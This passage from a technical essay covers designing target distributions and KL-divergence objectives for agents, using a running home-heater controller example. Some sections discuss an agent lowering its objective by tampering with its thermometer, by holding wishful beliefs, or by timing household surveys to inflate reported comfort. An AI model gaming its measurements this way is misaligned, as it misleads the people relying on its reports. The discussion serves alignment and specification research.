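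Sukhija and colleagues also derive their bonus from Hafner's divergence, but one step is doubtful. The actual distribution is the agent's forecast, averaged over its uncertainty about the rules, and the target combines the true rules with the reward. If the true rules are fixed, the gap between forecast and truth enters the objective as a non-negative KL divergence. Minimising it would steer the agent away from actions whose results it can't predict. The derivation gets the opposite sign by treating the forecast outcomes as if the true rules had generated them. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the bonus helps the agent explore than that it follows from the divergence.

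Later work deals with how to calculate the information. If a controller plans to try the same odd setting on Monday and Tuesday, it will learn less from Tuesday's trial. *CIG* (2026) accounts for this by scoring each step only for the information it adds to the stored data and the earlier steps of the same run. These scores sum to the information that the whole run gives about the model's parameters. Sukhija and colleagues leave out the dependence on data and treat the bonus like an ordinary reward. The exact scores have no closed form for deep networks, so *CIG* also has to approximate them.

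When the latents are skills, agents usually estimate the mutual information between skills and inputs with a decoder, a network that guesses the skill from the inputs. The true mutual information equals the decoder's score plus its average error, measured as a KL divergence. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025) argues that such objectives can conflict with exploration. The formula suggests that one reason is the decoder's larger errors in unfamiliar situations, which make scores there too low and give the agent a reason to stay where the decoder is already accurate.

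### Pointing at the right latent

A target over comfort is useful only if a variable in the agent's model represents comfort. A trained network may have hundreds of unlabeled internal variables, and the designer has to find the one that represents comfort or build it in. This is an instance of what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem: what people value depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, which may not correspond to anything in particular in an AI's model.

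Asking people doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in a distant country, but the pictures don't draw attention to it, so the person ranks that world about the same as one without the genocide. As *the pointers problem distilled* explains, an AI that learns only from such rankings will optimise people's estimates of what they value, so it will treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable. In the heater example, a daily survey of the household has the same weakness as a thermometer, because the controller could learn to send the survey just after people have had a hot bath, when they feel warm even if the house is cold.

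Even a goal that refers to the right variable in an agent's model can become undefined when the model changes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, which would leave its goal without a definite meaning.

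Retraining a network can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the boiler is off and the readings are cold on 90% of days and comfortable on 10%. After retraining, the latent that used to mean "comfortable" might correspond to the cold readings, while the other two latents split the comfortable ones equally. The target over the latents is still (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and the joint divergence is now 0, although the room hasn't changed.

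De Blanc proposes translating between the old model and the new one. His method searches for a pair of probabilistic mappings, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, and measures the errors by KL divergence. He tested it on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four squares and then learned it had five. In the best of ten runs, the method mapped each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one, so the goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. It mapped the middle square to the two old middle squares with probabilities of about one half each. This was an easy case, because the agent could see when it was at an end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

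A target distribution raises a further problem for this method. Suppose the original goal was to spend half the time on each of the two middle squares. After translation, an agent that never leaves the new middle square appears to divide its time almost equally between the old ones, so its divergence from the target is close to 0. This near-equal split comes from uncertainty in the translation, whereas the original goal required the agent to produce it by moving between the squares.

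### When beliefs can satisfy the target

The joint objective depends on the agent's belief, p(z|x), so the agent can lower the preference term by believing that the room is comfortable. The information term counteracts this because it contains ln τ(x|z), which measures how accurately the believed state predicts the reading. Suppose the reading is cold and the thermometer matches the room on 95% of days. The loss for each belief, in nats, is as follows.

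| Belief about the room | Distance from preferred states | Misfit with the reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly comfortable | 0.105 | 5.991 | 6.097 |
| Certainly cold | 2.996 | 0.049 | 3.044 |
| 95% cold | 2.665 | 0.331 | 2.996 |

The last row shows the belief that Bayes' rule gives under the target, which minimizes the objective. The objective is about twice as high for wishful thinking, so the accuracy term prevents it here.

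The protection is much weaker with a poor sensor. Suppose the thermometer follows the room on only 40% of days, and the room is in fact cold on half of days and comfortable on the rest. After a cold reading, the correct probability that the room is cold is 93%, but an agent that minimises the joint divergence estimates 43%. The agent uses the target over the room both as its goal and as its expectation before it sees the reading, so the household's wish for comfort shifts the estimate just as evidence of comfort would.

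The accuracy term also fails when the agent controls the sensor. Under policy W, the readings match the target. If the agent infers the room's state from those readings by Bayes' rule under the target, its beliefs match too, and the joint divergence is 0. Replacing the agent's beliefs with a correct record of the room gives a joint divergence of 4.78 nats, assuming the heating element only ever raises the reading. So a target over latents protects no better than a target over readings if the agent trusts the readings regardless of what it has done to the thermometer.

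Hafner and colleagues describe a way to keep preferences out of beliefs. The target is a preference-free predictive model multiplied by a separate factor for the reward on inputs. Millidge and colleagues show that a target of this kind splits the objective into a term for accurate inference and a divergence over observations. The preference factor doesn't depend on the latents, so it can't bias what the agent infers about them. But the preferences now apply only to observations, so policy W again satisfies them with its perfect readings.

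The designer can address both problems by separating belief formation from the evaluation of policies. The agent first forms its beliefs using a model that serves only to predict and that includes the effect of the heating element. It then predicts the state of the room under each policy and compares that prediction with the target, without changing its beliefs to improve the result. Policy W now gets its full 2.38 nats. Active inference makes a related separation, in which the agent optimises the exploration terms of its planning objective, the expected free energy, only through its actions and not through its beliefs. Separating the steps doesn't protect against forms of tampering that the predictive model leaves out, which will still look like success.

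### When the target is also the learned model

Hafner and colleagues suggest going further and using the agent's learned model of the world as its target, possibly without any task reward. The goal then changes as the model learns from experience. An agent that prefers what it can predict might shut itself in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens (the dark-room problem). Similarly, the heater could leave the boiler off all winter, until the retrained model predicts cold readings with certainty. If the model is flexible enough to fit any record, every policy has a divergence of 0 after retraining, so the target no longer favors any policy over another.

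SMiRL, a method that Berseth and colleagues introduced in 2019, deliberately makes predictability the goal. It rewards an agent for being in states that are likely under a model of its own recent experience. Staying in such states takes skill when the environment keeps disrupting them. A controller trained this way in a draughty house would have to act to keep the temperature steady, but its reward would not favour 21 °C over 8 °C.

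Hafner and colleagues accept that minimising surprise can lead to trivial solutions, but argue that minimising the divergence avoids them. The agent then visits inputs in proportion to how well its type of model can learn to predict them, and the information-gain terms stop it from settling in a dark room. They expect agents with more expressive models to end up in a wider range of situations. However, information gain fades as the agent learns. They answer that an agent in a complex environment is unlikely ever to learn everything, which is plausible for a robot in a city but less so for an agent whose environment is a boiler and one bedroom. A wide range of predictable situations also needn't be a good one, since a cold room can be as predictable as a warm one.

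Proponents of active inference usually reply that animals have built-in expectations of food and warmth, so a dark room without either soon becomes surprising. This works because those expectations stay fixed while the rest of the model learns. Somebody has to supply them to an artificial agent, and so still has to specify its goal.

Multiplying the learned model by a fixed reward factor adds a preference, but the resulting target also depends on what the model has learned. Suppose the boiler has been off, and the model has learned shares of (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). The designer multiplies these by the household's (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The combined target is cold on 36% of days and comfortable on 64%, so it still reflects the winter without heating. If the controller achieves this target and the model retrains on the result, the next target is comfortable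 on 97% of days, and the one after that on 99.8%. The target passes the household's 90% and approaches 100% because each round of retraining applies the same preference again. The controller therefore ends up as an ordinary reward maximiser, even though the household's three numbers stay the same.

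## Choosing the shape of the target

After choosing the variables, the designer decides how much probability each outcome gets. The household wrote (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for its room without explaining where the numbers came from. It could have made them up, computed them from a reward, copied them from last winter's log or arrived at them by answering questions. Each method depends on its own assumptions, which a reader can't identify from the numbers alone.

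### Writing it by hand

A thermostat has a setpoint, such as 21 °C. A target distribution also specifies how far and how often the temperature may depart from it. In *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024) propose interactive systems whose goals are target distributions. They acknowledge that the designer has to model these preferences explicitly. The paper is theoretical and doesn't include an implementation that would show how hard this is.

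Suppose the household chooses a bell curve centred on 21 °C. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the log density at 18 °C is 4.5 nats lower than at the centre. With a standard deviation of 2 °C, it is only 1.1 nats lower, so the controller will accept a cold morning more readily. But an agent that matches the target treats the width as the amount of variation the household wants, so the household can't use the width to express that it only tolerates variation.

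A curve with two peaks, at 17 °C and 21 °C, might suit people who like cool nights and warm days. The target then also has to include the time of day, because otherwise a controller that heats the room at night and lets it cool by day would match the target equally well.

The probabilities of rare outcomes are the hardest to choose. Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, suggest that a roboticist might give small probabilities to dangerous states, whatever the task, but it is harder to decide how small they should be. Most people can tell whether they want a room to be comfortable on 60% or 90% of days, but few have an opinion on whether it should be too hot on 1% or 0.1% of days.

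### Exponentiating a reward

A designer who already has a reward r can use a Boltzmann target, proportional to exp(r/β). Torresan and colleagues note that recent theoretical work in active inference defines the preference distribution this way. The designer can set the temperature β from a single judgement about how often an outcome should occur. With the earlier reward of 1 for a comfortable day and 0 for any other, the household's target of 90% comfortable days requires a β of 1/ln 18, or about 0.35.

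The target distribution depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose a new controller records five levels of cold, from chilly to freezing, each with a reward of 0. The weights are now 18 for comfortable and 1 for each of six bad outcomes, so the target share of comfortable days falls from 90% to 75%, although the reward and the temperature parameter haven't changed.

Multiplying exp(r/β) by a reference distribution solves this. If the reference gives a third of its probability to each of cold, comfortable and hot, and splits the cold third among the five degrees, the target returns to 90%. Somebody has to choose the reference, which then influences the target as much as the reward does. Developers who train language models toward a target usually use the starting model as the reference. Exponentiating also magnifies errors in the reward, which matters most when those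 errors have heavy tails.

### Spreading it evenly

A uniform target suits an agent that must practise before it is told its task. In Lee and colleagues' method, state marginal matching, the agent matches a target for the share of each episode it spends in each state. Their default target is uniform, but they also derive the best target for when the designer knows how likely each goal is but not which one will come up.

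Let g(x) be the probability that state x turns out to be the goal. An agent that matches τ is in state x at a randomly chosen moment of an episode with probability τ(x), so on average it needs at most 1/τ(x) episodes to reach x. Averaging over the possible goals gives

$$F(\tau)=\sum_x \frac{g(x)}{\tau(x)}.$$

We can minimise F while keeping the sum of τ at 1 by setting the derivative −g(x)/τ(x)² + λ to zero for every x, where λ is a constant. The solution is τ(x) ∝ √g(x), so the best target is flatter than the distribution of goals.

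Suppose the next tenant of a spare room will want it cold for storing apples with probability 0.05, comfortable with probability 0.90, and hot for drying washing with probability 0.05. The controller practises by producing one condition a day. If it copies these probabilities, the wait for the right condition averages three days, because each possible goal adds one day to the average. A uniform target also gives three days. The square-root target, (0.16, 0.68, 0.16), gives 1.95 days.

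With continuous states, an agent counts as reaching a goal when it comes within some distance of it. For this case, Lee and colleagues take the square root of a smoothed version of g. Their proof uses the target's density at a single point where it should use the total over a neighbourhood. The formula is therefore a good approximation only if the target changes little within that distance.

The derivation also assumes that the agent can match the target. Lee and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm, using a target distribution in which a block was on the left half of a table more often than on the right. Over four random seeds, their method ended about half as far from the target as soft actor-critic. A simpler method that counts visits did equally well, and no method matched the target exactly.

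A uniform target also requires specifying which states it covers. If it covers room temperatures from 5 °C to 40 °C, the controller will aim for 40 °C as often as for 20 °C. This may be fine in a simulator but not in an occupied house.

### Fitting it to examples

A designer can set the target's probabilities from the frequencies in recorded behaviour that people were happy with, instead of inventing numbers. In *Discrete fully probabilistic design*, Ferrentino, Chiacchio and Russo (2021) do this for a simulated pendulum. They divide states and actions into bins, then count how often each action followed each state and how often each new state followed each state-action pair. The examples come from a physically different pendulum and break limits that apply to the pendulum being controlled.

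Examples never contain every possible event, so the method adds a small constant to each count. The paper lets the designer choose the constant within a range. This choice affects how strongly the heater's controller avoids outcomes missing from the log, even if the engineer added the constant only to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the log shows that the boiler ran on high in a cold room ten times, and the room was comfortable the next day every time. With three room states and three boiler settings, the largest constant the paper suggests gives "still cold" a target probability of 0.37%, which is a log penalty of 5.6 nats. A constant one eleventh as large gives 0.033% and 8.0 nats.

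For a state and action that the examples never combine, the method makes every next state equally likely, so the divergence can be at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats. If the new house can't reproduce the familiar transitions, unfamiliar ones may give the controller a lower divergence simply because nobody recorded them.

A neural network fitted to examples can become overconfident where it has no data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy fitted to an expert's actions. For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is a Boltzmann target, proportional to the reference policy times exp(reward / penalty weight).

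Their reference policy gives a bell curve over actions in each state. If the agent's curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the reference has μ₀ and σ₀, the penalty is

$$D=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12 .$$

Suppose the boiler setting runs from 0 to 1. On an unusually windy day, the controller's curve has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, while the reference has mean 0.4 and standard deviation σ₀. The penalty is 2.0 nats if σ₀ is 0.1, 247 nats if it is 0.01, and about 25,000 nats if it is 0.001. The gradients that train the policy also grow in proportion to 1/σ₀².

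Rudner and colleagues found that this happens in practice. A network fitted by maximum likelihood concentrates on reproducing the demonstrations, and its variance shrinks towards zero in states the expert never visited. In one test they fixed the reference policy's mean at a level that earned 60% of the best score and changed only its variance. Smaller variances made the penalty and the gradients explode, and training slowed or collapsed. They could not test even smaller variances because the numbers overflowed.

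A lower limit on the variance stops the explosion but doesn't solve the problem. With a minimum σ₀ of 0.1, the windy-day penalty stays at 2.0 nats, but it still pulls the controller towards 0.4, a guess unsupported by data. The variance has to increase with distance from the demonstrations. Rudner and colleagues achieved this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain farther from its data. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave several reference policies the same means but different variances. Agents with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those whose variances came from neural networks succeeded at most 20% of the time, even when several networks were combined to improve the estimate.

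With 15,000 data points, one round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12, a moderate increase. On a simulated running task, however, the Gaussian process did as well with one demonstration as with fifteen, so a designer may not need fifteen.

Even a well-fitted distribution reflects the expert's circumstances as well as their intentions. If last winter's log shows 15% cold days because the boiler broke down in January, a target fitted to it includes those cold days. Someone still has to go through the log and remove the outcomes that nobody intended.

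### Separate factors for goals and constraints

In fully probabilistic design, the ideal distribution covers states and actions together. (Engineers also call it a reference probability, as *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) notes, which invites confusion with a reference policy.) For each step it splits into two factors:

$$\tau(x_k,u_k\mid x_{k-1})=\tau(x_k\mid x_{k-1},u_k)\;\tau(u_k\mid x_{k-1}).$$

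Zugarová and Guy describe the first factor as the targeted dynamics of the system and the second as preferences among actions. The household can put comfort in the first and gas consumption in the second.

If the room is cold this evening, the boiler's low setting leaves it cold or comfortable tomorrow with equal probability. On high, the probabilities of cold, comfortable and hot are 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The divergence from the household's target of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) is 0.857 nats for low and 0.021 for high. For a single step, the best policy gives each setting a probability proportional to its action factor times exp(−divergence). If the household sets the action factors to 0.8 for low and 0.2 for high to save gas, the controller uses high on only 37% of such evenings.

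If the target gives each setting a probability of 0.5, the controller uses high on 70% of cold evenings and low on the other 30%, because the even split is itself a preference for variety. To leave the setting entirely to the controller, the designer has to make the action factor equal to the policy, whatever that policy is. The factor then cancels out of the divergence, and the controller uses high on every cold evening.

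A small probability in the action factor is a soft constraint that enough discomfort will override, and a probability of zero prohibits the action. Neither can express a limit such as "high on at most 30% of evenings", but a designer can impose one by keeping the constraint outside the target. *Fully Probabilistic Design for Optimal Transport* (2022) formulates the whole problem this way. The ideal distribution describes what the designer would choose without the constraints, so it need not satisfy them. The solution is the distribution that satisfies the constraints with the smallest divergence from the ideal. Ferrentino and colleagues also apply limits directly to the action probabilities, so their examples don't have to respect those limits. With the even action factor and a 30% limit, the controller uses high on exactly 30% of cold evenings. If the gas supplier changes the limit, the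 household can leave its target unchanged.

### Asking people what they want

According to Kárný and Guy (2010), in *Preference elicitation in Fully Probabilistic Design of decision strategies*, an advantage of this approach is that the designer describes both the system and the aims in the language of probability. Most users don't think in those terms, though. Siváková and Kárný, in *Experiments with the User's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, note that ordinary users have no training in decision theory and state their preferences incompletely. They therefore propose using the user's feedback to elicit preferences while the system is already making decisions. In *Agent's Feedback in Preference Elicitation*, Kárný and Siváková explain that the method has to complete a partial statement of preferences and turn it into numbers.

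If the household says only that it wants to be "comfortable on nine days in ten", infinitely many targets satisfy this, so the specification has to be completed. One standard method, minimum discrimination information, selects the target with the smallest KL divergence from a reference distribution. Fully probabilistic design is based on this principle. A uniform reference gives a target of 5% cold, 90% comfortable and 5% hot days. If the reference is last winter's log, with 40% cold, 58% comfortable and 2% hot days, the target is 9.5% cold, 90% comfortable and 0.5% hot. Both targets match what the household said, but the second has only a tenth as many hot days.

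Feedback during use can correct such choices, but people can only react to outcomes they have experienced. A household that has never had a hot room in winter won't complain about the 0.005, so the probabilities of rare outcomes will likely stay at the values the method first assigned.

### Hard, soft and intermediate goals

Torresan and colleagues gave their four agents the same task but different targets, which isolates the effect of the target's shape. The world is a 3×3 grid without obstacles, and an agent has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. It always knows where it is, but it has to learn what each move does, which is always the same. The agent compares all 256 sequences of four moves. Six of them reach the goal, each with two moves down and two to the right.

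A hard target puts nearly all its probability on one square, while a soft target spreads it over the grid, with more on squares closer to the goal. Some agents had the same target at every step, centred on the final corner, and others had a different target for each step, which together traced out a route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps.

| Target | Without intermediate goals | With intermediate goals |
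|---|---|---|
| Hard | At the goal 14.2% of the time | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the 8th on |
| Soft | At the goal 15% of the time | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the 17th episode |

The figures in the middle column appear to be percentages of time steps. An agent can be at the goal on only one step in five, so they correspond to success in about 71% and 75% of episodes. In both groups without intermediate goals, success also dropped sharply around episode 50, then recovered quickly.

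The agents fail because the divergence can penalize a plan more for passing through known wrong squares than for having an uncertain outcome. They score a plan partly by its risk, which is the divergence of the states they predict from the target, added up over the steps. Suppose a hard target puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. A plan that the agent knows will work spends three steps on the wrong squares, at 4.6 nats each, and then reaches the goal, for a total risk of 13.9 nats. If the agent has hardly tried a plan, it may consider every square equally likely at each step. The risk is then only 1.9 nats a step, or 7.6 in total, so the unknown plan looks better than the one that works. With a hard target for every step of the route, the known plan's risk is only 0.3 nats, far below the unknown plan's.

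In the experiment, the risk of some failing plans fell below that of the successful ones. The agents still mostly reached the goal because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each move and took the move with the highest total, rather than following the best-scoring plan. Torresan and colleagues recommend softer targets to limit the problem when there are no intermediate goals.

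The agents with intermediate goals settled on one route, so they learned less about their moves than the agents without them, which found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that finding all six might help if a path were blocked, but they did not test this.

Results from a grid this small can show that a mechanism exists, but not how much it matters elsewhere. With ten agents of each kind, the gap between 14.2% and 15% may be due to chance. It is unsurprising that the hard intermediate goals succeeded, because together they spell out the solution, and a designer who knows the right square for every step has little need for an agent that plans. Torresan and colleagues compare soft targets to dense rewards, and intermediate goals to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for partial progress. Choosing a target's shape therefore raises some of the same problems as designing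 a reward.

### When no policy can reach the target

No plan could match the soft targets with intermediate goals either. Each plan is a fixed list of moves, so it puts the agent on one square at each step, while the target spreads its probability over several. Every plan's risk settled between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between plans that worked and plans that failed. A random mixture of plans would have come closer to the target, but the agents scored each plan separately.

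An agent that can't match its target settles, at best, on the nearest distribution it can reach. Suppose that in a hard winter the boiler has only two useful settings. On low, the room is cold on 40% of days and comfortable on 60%. On high, it is comfortable on 80% and hot on 20%. The controller can mix the two in any proportion. If it uses high on a fraction q of days, the room's distribution is

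$$p=\big(0.4(1-q),\;0.6+0.2q,\;0.2q\big).$$

No value of q makes the room comfortable on 90% of days. The table shows the mixture with the smallest D(p‖τ) for each of three targets. All three assign 90% probability to comfort and differ only in how they divide the remaining 10% between cold and hot.

| Target (cold, comfortable, hot) | Days on high | Cold | Comfortable | Hot | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
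| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 80% | 8% | 76% | 16% | 0.095 |
| (0.09, 0.90, 0.01) | 43% | 23% | 69% | 9% | 0.211 |
| (0.099, 0.90, 0.001) | 10% | 36% | 62% | 2% | 0.294 |

In a normal winter, when the controller can match its target, the household would barely notice the difference between these targets. A season of 180 days would have nine hot days under the first, about two under the second and probably none under the third. In the hard winter, someone who replaces the first target with the third, writing 0.001 to mean "hardly ever", raises the share of cold days from 8% to 36% and also gets fewer comfortable days.

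The small probabilities determine how the controller trades hot days against cold ones. Under the first target, a hot day and a cold day have the same log probability. Under the third, a hot day's log probability is lower than a cold day's by ln 99, or 4.6 nats, so the controller accepts many cold days to avoid a few hot ones. A designer has to settle such trade-offs from the start when writing a reward function, but can postpone them with a target distribution only as long as some policy can match the target.

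A designer can find such problems before the controller runs. With a model of the house, the designer can easily compute the nearest reachable distribution for several versions of the target and show the household the results as numbers of days. People with no preference between 1% and 0.1% will probably have one between 14 cold days and 65. If they prefer to keep the boiler on high all winter, with 36 hot days and no cold ones, none of the three targets matches what they want.

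## Choosing the divergence and its direction

The boiler mixtures for the hard winter minimised D(p‖τ), the reverse KL from their targets. If the household keeps the target (0.099, 0.90, 0.001) but the designer minimises D(τ‖p), the forward KL, the controller runs the boiler on high on 61% of days instead of 10%. The room is then cold on 16% of days instead of 36%, and hot on 12% instead of 2%. When no policy can match the target, the direction of the divergence can change the result as much as the target's numbers do.

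### Averages and zeros

Written out, the forward KL is

$$D(\tau\,\|\,p)=\sum_x \tau(x)\ln\frac{\tau(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Reverse KL weights each outcome by how often the agent produces it, and forward KL weights it by its target probability. The household gave hot days a target probability of 0.001 because they should hardly ever happen. Forward KL also uses that number as the weight on hot days, so having too many of them barely increases the divergence, except by taking probability from other outcomes.

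Reverse KL is infinite if the agent ever produces an outcome that has zero probability under the target, while forward KL is infinite if the agent never produces an outcome that the target gives positive probability. A controller that keeps the room comfortable every day has a reverse KL of 0.105 nats from the household's usual target of (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for cold, comfortable and hot days. Its forward KL is infinite because cold and hot days never occur.

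Suppose a target gives burst pipes a probability of zero, and a controller bursts a pipe on 1% of days but otherwise matches the target. Its reverse KL is infinite, while its forward KL is only −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats. A designer who wants to prohibit an outcome therefore can't use forward KL and could use reverse KL instead. But if every available policy has some chance of bursting a pipe, every policy's reverse KL is infinite and the designer can't rank them.

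Forward KL can leave some outcomes with very little coverage, because it stays finite even when their probability is tiny. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows this for an agent that maximises reward minus β times the forward KL from a reference distribution. If the best outcome's reward is at least Δ higher than any other's, the other outcomes' combined probability is at most β/Δ times their combined probability in the reference. For example, suppose the reference gives a cold, comfortable and hot room a third each, and comfortable has a reward 1 higher than the other two. If β is 0.03, the room is comfortable on at least 98% of days.

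### When the target is out of reach

Suppose a tenant who tests outdoor clothing rents the spare room. She wants it cold on nearly half of days, comfortable occasionally, and hot on the rest, so her target is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). Only two policies are available.

| Policy | Cold | Comfortable | Hot | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.633 | 1.581 |
| Y | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.681 | 0.321 |

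X is better by reverse KL and Y by forward KL. Over 180 days, X gives her about 176 cold days and two hot ones, so it almost entirely misses the hot half of her goal. Y gives her 60 days of each kind, so a third are comfortable, though she allowed for only 2%. X has a low reverse KL because cold days, the only kind it produces too often, are only twice as common as she wanted. Its forward KL is high mainly because hot days, which have a weight of 0.49, are 49 times rarer than she wanted.

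If the controller can choose between X and Y at random each day, the policies that minimize the two divergences become more similar. Reverse KL is lowest when the controller chooses X on 59% of days, and forward KL is lowest when it chooses X on 24%. If a better boiler can produce the target exactly, the same policy minimizes both divergences, because both are zero only at that policy.

Researchers often call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mode-covering, where a mode is a peak of the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes forward KL as spreading probability over all the major modes, while reverse KL could collapse onto one. But collapse needs some further cause, such as a policy that can represent only one peak, or training that gets stuck. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example without collapse,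 in which the target is a mixture of two bell curves. The reward is the logarithm of how much more likely an output is under the target than under the reference policy, and a reverse-KL penalty discourages leaving the reference. The optimal policy is exactly the two-peaked mixture.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compares the two directions when the target is a Boltzmann distribution over actions based on their expected long-run reward. It proves stronger guarantees for reverse KL. Reducing reverse KL by enough, on average over states, improves the policy, but reducing forward KL can make the policy worse unless the reduction is large and further assumptions hold. In the clothing tester's room, for example, switching from X to Y cuts forward KL by 80% but raises the share of comfortable days, which are useless to her, from 1% to 33%.

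In small environments with continuous actions, Chan and colleagues found that reverse KL could converge faster, but sometimes to a poor local solution. Forward KL led to a more varied policy and more exploration, but a worse final policy. They found no significant difference with discrete actions or on standard benchmarks, and suspect that most of the benchmark targets have a single peak.

### Divergences between the two directions

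Both directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences:

$$D_f(p\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_x \tau(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{\tau(x)}\right),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u ln u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −ln u gives forward KL. An outcome with a target probability of zero adds p(x) times f′(∞), the slope that f approaches as u grows. This slope is infinite for reverse KL and zero for forward KL, which is why only reverse KL can prohibit an outcome.

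Another choice, f(u) = ½|u − 1|, gives total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is never more than 1, even if one distribution assigns zero probability to outcomes that the other does not. The clothing tester would get Y, which has a total variation of 0.31 from her target, compared with 0.49 for X.

The α family joins the two directions with a single parameter:

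$$D_\alpha(p\,\|\,\tau)=\frac{\sum_x p(x)^{\alpha}\,\tau(x)^{1-\alpha}-1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}.$$

The divergence approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. At α = ½ the values are 0.892 for X and 0.440 for Y, and at α = 2 they are 0.483 and 2.505. The preference changes from Y to X at about α = 0.95, so in this example the divergence gives the same preference as forward KL over most of the range between 0 and 1. For α strictly between 0 and 1 the divergence is always finite, which makes it easier to compute, but it can't be used to forbid or require an outcome.

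### Matching a single goal state

Agarwal, Stone and colleagues (2023), in *f-Policy Gradients*, used f-divergences to train agents that have to reach a goal. The usual reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal learns nothing. Their agent instead minimises the f-divergence between the share of time it spends in each state and a target that puts all its probability on the goal state, g. (The paper calls D(p‖τ) forward KL, the opposite of the usual name. The usual names apply below.)

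Their main theorem states that minimising the divergence gives the policy with the highest reward whenever f′(∞) is finite. With all the target's probability on g, the divergence is

$$D_f(p\,\|\,\tau)=f\big(p(g)\big)+f'(\infty)\,\big(1-p(g)\big).$$

The slope of the divergence with respect to p(g) is f′(p(g)) − f′(∞). Because f is convex, this slope is never positive, so more time at the goal never raises the divergence. For forward KL, the divergence is −ln p(g). If the goal is a comfortable room, this is 0.105 for policy A and 0.020 for policy B, so forward KL ranks them in the same order as the simple reward. The proof covers only single-state goals, for which matching the target and maximising the reward are equivalent.

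Reverse KL fails the theorem's condition because it becomes infinite if the agent spends any time away from the goal, so the designer has to give the other states some small probability in the target. The agent then maximises the expected value of ln τ plus the usual entropy bonus, applied here to the distribution of states it visits. If the target is a bell curve around the goal, ln τ falls with the squared distance from the goal, which is a common hand-made reward for this kind of task.

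To train the agent, Agarwal and colleagues derive a gradient in which −f′(p/τ) acts as a reward. For reverse KL this is, apart from a constant, ln(τ/p), which changes with the agent's behaviour. For forward KL it is τ/p. While the clothing tester's controller follows X, a hot day gets 3.9 and a cold day −0.7 under reverse KL. Under forward KL they get 49 and 0.5, which pushes the controller much harder towards the missing hot days. In experiments, an agent trained by a standard algorithm with the reverse-KL signal as an ordinary reward performed poorly.

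The first test used a grid in which the agent had to go around a wall to enter a room. After 500 updates, the forward-KL agent had the best pattern of visits for the goal, as the theorem predicts, and the reverse-KL agent spread its visits more widely. The next tests used three continuous mazes, with success rates averaged over 100 episodes and three random seeds. The reverse-KL agent did about as well as the alternatives in the easiest maze and better in the two harder ones. It also beat two earlier state-matching methods on a robot-arm task and when the goals were far from the starting points.

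Reverse KL outperformed all the other f-divergences in the mazes, including those for which the theorem guarantees an optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The theorem describes the policy at the minimum, but an agent that never finds the goal doesn't reach that minimum. The paper shows success rates only as curves and uses only three seeds, so the ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps.

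The method needs fresh data from the current policy for each round of training. The 2023 paper leaves goal distributions with several peaks to future work. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which the agent must find many rewarding states and visit them about equally often. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar gradient for matching an expert's behaviour and reuses each batch of data over several updates.

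### Tsallis divergences in fully probabilistic design

Control engineers have begun to replace KL for a different reason. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* proposes the Tsallis divergence for systems with long memory or heavy tails, such as financial markets and the climate, where extreme outcomes are more common than a bell curve would allow. The Tsallis divergence replaces the logarithm in reverse KL with

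$$\ln_r(v)=\frac{v^{\,r-1}-1}{r-1},$$

which approaches the ordinary logarithm as r goes to 1. It equals r times the α-divergence with α = r, so for a given r the two rank policies identically.

A designer who worries about rare accidents would want a larger r, because it penalizes an excess of them more heavily relative to a shortfall. Suppose the target allows a burst pipe on 0.1% of days and the controller has one on 1%, or the target allows 1% and the controller has 0.1%. KL penalizes the tenfold excess about twice as much as the tenfold shortfall. Setting r = 2 penalizes the excess ten times as much, and r = ½ penalizes the two equally. The paper describes a larger r as making the divergence less sensitive to rare events, which is misleading for events that are rare in the target.

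Switching from KL to the Tsallis divergence also changes the form of the optimal policy. With KL, the policy weights each action by its target probability times exp(−cost). With Tsallis, a power of a linear function of the cost replaces the exponential. The table shows how often the controller uses the boiler's higher-cost setting when the target gives both settings equal probability.

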